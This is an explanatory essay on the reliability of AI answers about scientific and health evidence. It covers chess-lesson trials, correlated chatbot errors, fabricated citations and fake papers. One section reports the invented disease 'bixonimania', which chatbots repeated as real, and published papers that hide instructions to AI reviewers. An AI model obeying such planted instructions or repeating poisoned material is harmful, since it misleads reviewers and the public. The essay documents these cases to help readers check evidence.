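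For music and memory exercises, the gain nearly disappeared in the better studies. For chess, only one study in the meta-analysis had an active control group, so the 0.34 comes almost entirely from weaker studies without one. Sala and Gobet had produced the most encouraging number on chess themselves. A year later, they warned readers not to rely on it, writing that the results of all three meta-analyses might seem "cautiously promising" but were not.

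They also explain why the claim seems plausible. Chess players outscore other people on tests of cognitive ability by about half a standard deviation. But clever people may be more likely to take up chess and keep playing it, so this doesn't show that chess made them clever. An AI answer that used the comparison as evidence that chess lessons make people cleverer would cite a real source that doesn't support its claim.

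Later studies have not supported the claim. *Does chess instruction improve mathematical problem-solving ability?* adds two experiments with active control groups and notes that skills rarely carry over between subjects that have little in common. *Cognitive Training*, a 2022 review, says chess studies with active control groups are still too few to pool, but the few that exist suggest no benefit outside chess.

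#### The English trial

Much of this sceptical work comes from Sala and Gobet, so evidence from other researchers is worth looking for. Jerrim, Macmillan and colleagues ran a large randomised trial because they thought the earlier studies had weak designs (*Does Teaching Children How to Play Cognitively Demanding Games*, 2018). According to the Education Endowment Foundation's *Chess in Primary Schools*, the trial involved 4,009 pupils aged nine and ten in 100 English schools. That is about three quarters as many children as in all 24 studies in the meta-analysis combined.

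An experienced player gave the chess group 30 hours of lessons during the 2013/14 school year, usually in place of subjects such as music or PE. The trial's ISRCTN registry entry shows that the children sat their national tests in June 2015, a year after the lessons ended. According to the chess website's report *School Chess Fails PR Test*, there was no significant difference in maths.

That leaves the question of how large a benefit the trial could have missed. The trial assigned whole schools to chess or to normal lessons, and children in the same school tend to have similar scores. The 4,009 pupils therefore provide less information than 4,009 unrelated children would. If about 15 per cent of the variation in scores is between schools, which is a plausible figure for tests like these, the equivalent number of unrelated children is

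4,009 / (1 + 39 × 0.15) ≈ 585

The 39 is the average number of other pupils in the trial from a child's own school. With 585 children split evenly between two groups, the standard error is √(4 / 585), or about 0.08 standard deviations. If chess raised maths scores by 0.38 standard deviations, a trial of this size would detect the effect more than 99 per cent of the time, compared with only about a quarter of the time if the effect were 0.10. Adjusting for the children's earlier scores would improve these odds somewhat.

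The trial is therefore strong evidence against the benefit that the meta-analysis suggested, but weak evidence against a very small one. It had no active control group, but that would tend to make chess look better. Supporters of chess could reply that 30 hours is too little, since longer courses showed larger gains in the 2016 meta-analysis. The children may also have made gains that faded before the tests a year later, but a school that wants better results in national tests would care about lasting gains.

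#### Asking again, and settling on a confidence

A reader can ask a second tool the question in neutral words: "Do chess lessons raise, lower or make no difference to primary pupils' maths scores, compared with other activities?" They can then ask for the case against its answer. It helps to check whether each reply mentions the English trial and the type of control group. A reply that leaves out both and relies on the 2016 average deserves little weight, even if it has many links.

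On this evidence, a reasonable reader could be about 95 per cent confident that a year of weekly chess lessons raises average maths scores a year later by less than 0.2 standard deviations, and about 80 per cent confident that the gain is below 0.1. These are judgements, and another careful reader might choose somewhat different numbers. They don't apply to individual children, to much longer courses or to reading, for which the evidence here is thinner.

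Writing this down makes it easier to say in advance what would change the reader's view. A gain of 0.2 or more in a large randomised trial with an active control group should change it a lot, while another small study with a passive control group should hardly change it at all. Most of the evidence above is from 2018 or earlier, so it is worth searching for newer trials before a school spends money. None of this is a reason to stop children who enjoy chess from playing it.

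### When to stop and ask an expert

Someone with alarming symptoms should get medical help straight away, without checking citations. Someone facing a decision that could do serious or lasting harm, such as whether to stop a prescribed medicine, should also go straight to a doctor or pharmacist. Research on average patients may not apply to a person with kidney disease who takes four other drugs, and a doctor or pharmacist will know which of those details matter.

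For less urgent questions, a reader may learn from following the procedure that they can't check the answer alone. Two good reviews may disagree because of a statistical choice that the reader can't evaluate, or the answer may depend on a study that they can't open. If the tools keep giving different answers and no review exists, more searching by a non-specialist is unlikely to settle the matter. A librarian can often help with the search and with access to studies, but judging the evidence takes someone who works in the field.

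The hour of checking still helps, because it gives the reader a specific claim, the main sources and the point they disagree on. The DeepFact study suggests that experts also do better when they have a specific dispute to judge. A busy researcher is likely to give a more useful reply to "Does the lack of active control groups matter here?" than to "Is chess good for children?"

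## Harm beyond the single reader

When a newspaper prints a false claim about a medicine, some readers recognise the error and complain. A chatbot's answer usually has one reader, so thousands of people could get the same wrong answer from the same system without learning that others had. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, non-experts went along with the model's answer 82 per cent of the time.

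### How one error reaches many people

Suppose 1,000 people each ask a different doctor whether a supplement works, and each doctor has an independent 10 per cent chance of being wrong. About 100 people will be misinformed, and almost certainly between 70 and 130. Now suppose they all ask one AI system, which also has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong but gives everyone the same answer. The average number misinformed is still 100, but the actual number will be either zero or 1,000. The error is also harder to discover. If someone misinformed by a doctor compares answers with another patient, the answers will differ 90 per cent of the time, which users of the AI system can't find out this way because they all received the same answer.

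Real chatbots fall somewhere between these extremes. Yun and colleagues found that the same model often changes its verdict when asked twice, so some people would get a different answer. Yet even different models tend to make the same mistakes. A developer can fix an error for all future users at once, as Consensus partly did with retracted papers, but the fix doesn't reach anyone who has already read the wrong answer.

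For a rough idea of the numbers, OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that more than 40 million people ask ChatGPT about healthcare every day. Suppose 5 per cent of them ask one question each about a contested claim, 9 per cent of the answers are wrong, and people believe 80 per cent of the wrong answers. The number misled each day is then

40,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.09 × 0.8 = 144,000

Only the 40 million figure describes actual use of ChatGPT, and it covers every health topic, including insurance. The 5 per cent is a guess, the 80 per cent comes from Steyvers and colleagues' experiment, and the 9 per cent comes from a different product, Google's AI Overviews. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, the start-up Oumi, working for the *New York Times*, checked 4,326 Google searches and found that AI Overviews answered 91 per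 cent correctly with the newer of two models. Google says the study has "serious holes". The test used simple factual questions, and the error rate for contested claims is probably higher. If the error rate were 20 per cent, the result would be 320,000 people a day. If it stayed at 9 per cent but only 1 per cent of users asked about contested claims, the result would be about 29,000.

Larger figures in the press depend on similar guesses. Chandler (2026), in *Google AI Overviews*, estimates that about 225 billion summaries a year are false or misleading. This estimate is 9 per cent of half of Google's 5 trillion annual searches, so it applies the error rate from a quiz to searches of every kind.

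### False references in published reports

Some AI answers end up in documents that other people rely on. In October 2025 the consulting firm KPMG published a report on how companies use AI. GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, examined the report in June 2026. According to Going Concern's *KPMG Redefines Excellence in the Age of AI*, GPTZero found that five of the report's 45 citations pointed accurately to real sources, 28 had paraphrased titles or made-up details for a real source, and 12 were too vague or flawed to judge.

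The KPMG report's false claims were a more serious problem than its garbled references. The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report* says the report made false claims about how the bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service and two transport operators were using AI. KPMG withdrew the report and began an investigation, according to The Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report*. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) notes that the extent of AI's role is unconfirmed. GPTZero's chief executive warned that people and AI systems recycle such reports because they trust the big consulting firms. This could have happened during the more than seven months the report was public, but the warning isn't evidence that it did.

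Public bodies have also published fake references. Retraction Watch found at least 14 in a World Bank paper on obesity trends, and *Science* reported in 2025 that Trump administration officials had played down fake citations in a prominent report on children's health.

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers by looking up each cited title in two large indexes and then in Google Scholar. Some references failed this check even before ChatGPT because of typing errors or obscure sources, so the study used the earlier failure rate as a baseline and attributed only the excess to AI. The table shows its estimates for August 2025.

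| Collection | Share of references that were invented | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv (preprints, mainly physics, mathematics and computing) | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv (biology preprints) | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (social science and law preprints) | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (published biomedical papers) | 0.27% | 8,140 |

These collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025, if the trend continued to the end of the year. Most of the affected papers had only a few invented references among many real ones. About 79 per cent of the invented references in papers submitted to arXiv got past its moderators. Zhao and colleagues also traced bioRxiv preprints to their journal versions and found that 85 per cent of the invented references were still there.

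The *Lancet* audit by Maxim Topaz's team, which produced the figure of one paper in 277, found only 4,046 fabricated references in just over three years of PubMed Central papers. That is about half of what Zhao and colleagues estimate for August 2025 alone. One likely reason is that Topaz's team checked only references with a PubMed identifier. In Seifi and Seyfi's test, hardly any invented references had an identifier that led to a matching paper. A weakness of Zhao and colleagues' estimate is that it assumes only AI raised the failure rate after 2022.

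Authors have also begun to copy invented references from one another. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of titles that match no real publication but appear in Google Scholar because other papers cite them. Their check accepted a title as real if several papers cited it, so an invented reference that enough authors had copied would have passed. An AI tool that checks references in a similar way would make the same mistake, and future models will probably learn from papers that cite invented work.

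An invented reference can make an unsupported sentence look well supported, and a tool that quotes the sentence will pass that impression on. The reference contains no data, so it can't shift a meta-analysis. The harm depends on what the reference was for. Topaz told Retraction Watch that 91 per cent of the affected papers had only one or two fabricated references, many of them probably honest mistakes. At the other extreme, 18 of the 30 references in a urology paper were fake. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, called the audit "simplistic" because it counted trivial and essential references alike. He considers inaccurate and biased citations of real papers a bigger problem.

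The audit found that review articles, which AI tools rely heavily on, had a 57 per cent higher rate of fabricated references than other papers. More than 98 per cent of the affected papers had received no correction or other response from their publishers by the time of the audit.

### Fake and mass-produced papers

A fake trial does more damage than a fake reference because it supplies numbers. Suppose a useless pill is tested in ten honest trials, each with 100 people per group, and half of both groups catch a cold in every trial. Someone then publishes three fabricated trials of the same size, each reporting colds in 30 per cent of people on the pill and 50 per cent on the placebo. A simple pooling of all 13 trials gives a benefit of 4.9 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 1.1 to 8.7, so the pill appears to work. A random-effects model would widen the interval just enough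 to include zero. Even a vote count would do better here, because only three of the 13 trials favour the pill.

Something like this happened with real reviews before chatbots, when someone had to write each paper by hand. The blog post *Does identification of misconduct in studies affect medical guidelines?* quotes research by Avenell and colleagues on a small group of trial reports affected by misconduct. By 2016, 1,158 publications had cited them, including 68 reviews, guidelines and clinical trials. Avenell's team judged that the findings of 13 guidelines or reviews would probably change without the suspect trials. Two years later, only one of the 68 appeared to have been reassessed.

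Papers are now much quicker to write. In October 2026 arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month. Its notice, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, says monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September.

Growth in the number of papers does not necessarily mean that their quality is falling. Kusumegi and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of large language models*, found that language models help people who are not native English speakers write up their work. They also found that polished prose has become a less reliable sign of quality, which makes weak papers harder for moderators to spot. Some of the growth seems to come from careless work. Zhao and colleagues found more invented references in papers with stronger signs of AI-assisted writing. Senior authors whose arXiv papers contained such references had published 62 per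 cent less than comparable authors before 2023, but had caught up by 2025.

This evidence doesn't show how much the flood of papers has changed AI tools' answers. In DRNoise, a single false document overturned most of an agent's correct answers, but the test used invented business records rather than scientific papers. A more direct test would ask a tool the same medical questions twice, once with its full index and once without the papers that integrity checks had flagged.

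### Material planted for AI tools to find

In early 2024 a team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented an eye condition called bixonimania, supposedly caused by screens, and published two blog posts and two preprints about it. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* describes the clues they left for readers of the papers. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", the acknowledgements thanked a colleague at the Starship Enterprise, and at least one paper stated that it was made up.

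By April 2024, Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT were all describing bixonimania, a fake disease, as real. Some of these replies answered questions that named the disease, but others answered questions about discoloured eyelids. According to *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease*, three scientists in India were also fooled, and cited the preprints as genuine in a paper that the journal *Cureus* later retracted. The newsletter aicentral says the journal retracted it only because *Nature* made enquiries. The newsletter also debunks a viral claim that ChatGPT had diagnosed 40 million people with bixonimania. That number was OpenAI's estimate of how many people ask about health each day.

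Those chatbots are old, and an invented disease is an easy target because the only documents about it are fake. Someone trying to change what AI tools report about vitamin D would have to compete with hundreds of real papers. But the experiment does show that planting false information can take little effort when nobody else has written about the subject, as with a new supplement or an obscure ingredient.

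Unlike Osmanovic Thunström's team, which had nothing to sell, other people who plant material have an interest in the result. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports on published papers that contain instructions to AI reviewers. Their authors presumably wanted to get past peer review, but the instructions remain in the text, where any literature tool can read them.

A company can also influence AI answers without deceiving anyone. Wan, Wallace and Klein found that models favour pages that closely match the question, so a seller who publishes many pages in the words customers type might gain an advantage over a careful review written in technical language. The motive isn't new, since industry-supported reviews recommended their sponsors' drugs long before chatbots existed.

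### Illusions of understanding

The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett argue in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024) that even accurate AI tools could leave science worse off. They start from a finding in psychology that people who can draw on someone else's knowledge tend to mistake it for their own. AI tools encourage the same mistake because their answers are fluent and always available.

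Messeri and Crockett describe three illusions that could follow. Researchers may believe they understand a subject more deeply than they do. They may think they are exploring every explanation when they are exploring only those an AI tool can handle. And they may think the tool is objective, although it reflects its makers' choices and the viewpoints in its training data. Someone who reads a long answer with 50 citations could have all three illusions, especially if the tool discarded another 500 papers.

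The larger worry is that if everyone uses the same AI tools, scientists could produce more papers but understand less. Messeri and Crockett compare relying on the same tools to growing a single crop, which is efficient but vulnerable to pests. If researchers favour questions that suit AI, other methods may fall out of use. If AI replaces people with different backgrounds and training, fewer people will be left to notice what it misses.

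If many people rely on the same AI tool, it could hide disagreements among experts, and trust in experts works partly through those disagreements. The objection that all knowledge depends on trusting others is a fair reply to the worry about individual understanding, but it is less convincing here. No doctor has personally checked the trials behind every drug they prescribe, and a patient who trusts a Cochrane review understands the evidence no better than one who trusts a chatbot.

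Evidence on whether AI narrows research is mixed. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, found that scientists who use AI publish more and get more citations, while the range of topics that science covers shrinks by nearly 5 per cent. But most of the AI in their data analysed measurements or images rather than literature. Kusumegi and colleagues found that language models led researchers to more diverse earlier work. Zhao and colleagues found that in papers containing invented references, the real references favoured already prominent authors. The last two findings could both be right, because people who paste in references without checking them may also search less widely.

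The closest evidence about the public comes from Melumad and Yun, who found that people learn less deeply from ChatGPT than from a web search. But ordinary searching is often narrow too, and Leung and Urminsky's results suggest that a developer could design a shared tool to broaden millions of people's view of a subject.

### New rules and whether anyone follows them

In October 2025, four organisations that publish systematic reviews (Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence) issued a joint position on AI (Flemyng et al., 2025). Under this position, reviewers may use AI if they can show that it won't compromise the rigour of the review, but a person must oversee it and the reviewers remain responsible for the result. They must declare any AI that makes or suggests a judgement, such as whether to include a study, how biased the study is or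 what GRADE rating the evidence deserves. The declaration should give the tool's name and version, the reason for trusting it, its known limitations and any financial interest the reviewers have in it. Reviewers generally don't need to declare help with spelling and grammar.

The position supports a set of recommendations called RAISE (Responsible AI in Evidence Synthesis), which also covers the companies that make the tools. Under RAISE, these companies should publish how a tool works, how they tested it and where it performs badly. Reviewers should decide whether to use a tool, use it with extra checks or not use it. Thomas and Hair, in *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*, acknowledge that the field hasn't agreed how accurate a tool must be. They also warn that "summarisation is not synthesis", a distinction that most chatbots' answers to the public don't reflect.

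Good data on compliance with the joint position don't exist yet, but Bastounis, Lagojda and colleagues (2026) provide a baseline in *Bibliometric, methodological and reporting characteristics of systematic reviews*. They examined 188 reviews, found in May 2025, that declared AI use. Only two shared their prompts. In 92 per cent of the reviews, the authors said they had used AI only for writing, so the new rules would have required little from most of them. Only 42 per cent of the reviews had a registered protocol, and only 8.5 per cent rated the certainty of their evidence. The study had no comparison group, so these weaknesses may have nothing to do with AI. It also couldn't count reviewers who used AI without saying so.

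The evidence on testing is no better. In *Large language models for systematic reviews*, Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues looked at 229 studies that tested language models on 440 review tasks. A basic safeguard is to fix the test questions before adjusting the prompts, so that nobody tunes the prompts to the test. For all but one of the tasks (99.8 per cent), the researchers who ran the tests didn't report doing this. They may have done it anyway, but readers can't tell, so high accuracy figures for such tools deserve some caution.

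Journals' rules on AI have had little visible effect. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, found that about 70 per cent of 5,114 leading journals had an AI policy, and nearly all of these policies allowed its use but required authors to disclose it. AI-assisted writing grew just as fast in journals with a policy as in those without. Among 75,172 papers published since 2023 whose full text the researchers could search, 76 disclosed AI help with writing. Disclosure was rising, but in early 2025 there was only about one disclosure for every 40 papers with statistical signs of AI. Some authors may have used AI only to correct their English, and the researchers' method can't distinguish this from using AI to write the paper.

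Penalties are a more recent approach. arXiv now threatens a one-year ban for authors who submit unchecked AI output, including invented references, according to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*. Two former editors of leading medical journals want to retract every paper with an invented reference, but Topaz and others would reserve retraction for papers whose conclusions depend on one. Topaz's team also recommends that publishers check references automatically before peer review. Software can do this fairly well, but it won't catch a real paper cited for a claim it doesn't contain.

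Nearly all these rules apply to people who write or publish research. They give little protection to a member of the public who asks a chatbot about vitamin D, because the company behind the chatbot isn't publishing a review. Laws on health answers mostly deal with how companies present their products. California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, forbids AI products from implying that a licensed health professional is giving the advice. It doesn't require answers to match the evidence or indicate how certain that evidence is.

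### What slow and missing reviews cost

Doctors and parents can be badly misled when nobody has combined the evidence. For decades, many experts advised parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts. Gilbert and colleagues (2005) pooled past studies of sudden infant death and found that the evidence available by 1970 already showed nearly three times the odds of death for babies who slept on their fronts as for those who slept on their backs. Campaigns for back sleeping began only around 1990. The researchers estimated that a systematic review in 1970 might have prevented more than 10,000 infant deaths in the UK and at least 50,000 across Europe, the United States and Australasia.

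Reviewers still work slowly compared with the demand for answers. Among the reviews that Bastounis et al. could date, the typical team took 267 days just to go from registering a protocol to submitting a paper. Teams in a hurry often have one person screen the abstracts, which Flemyng et al. say carries an estimated 13 per cent risk of wrongly excluding a relevant study. They suggest that AI could reduce this risk by acting as a second screener. An AI error matters less in that role because a person has also read the abstract.

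A review also has to reach people when they need it, in a form they can understand. About seven in ten health conversations with ChatGPT take place outside normal clinic hours, according to OpenAI figures reported by Healthcare Dive. Many of these people would otherwise have had to wait or guess. Requiring companies to refuse every health question would prevent some errors, but it would also deny these people answers that would have been right on many topics.

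In 1970, most published advice favoured putting babies to sleep on their fronts, so an AI tool that repeated the majority view would have quickly given parents the wrong answer. To help them, it would have had to find the few studies that compared sleeping positions and give those studies more weight than the textbooks.
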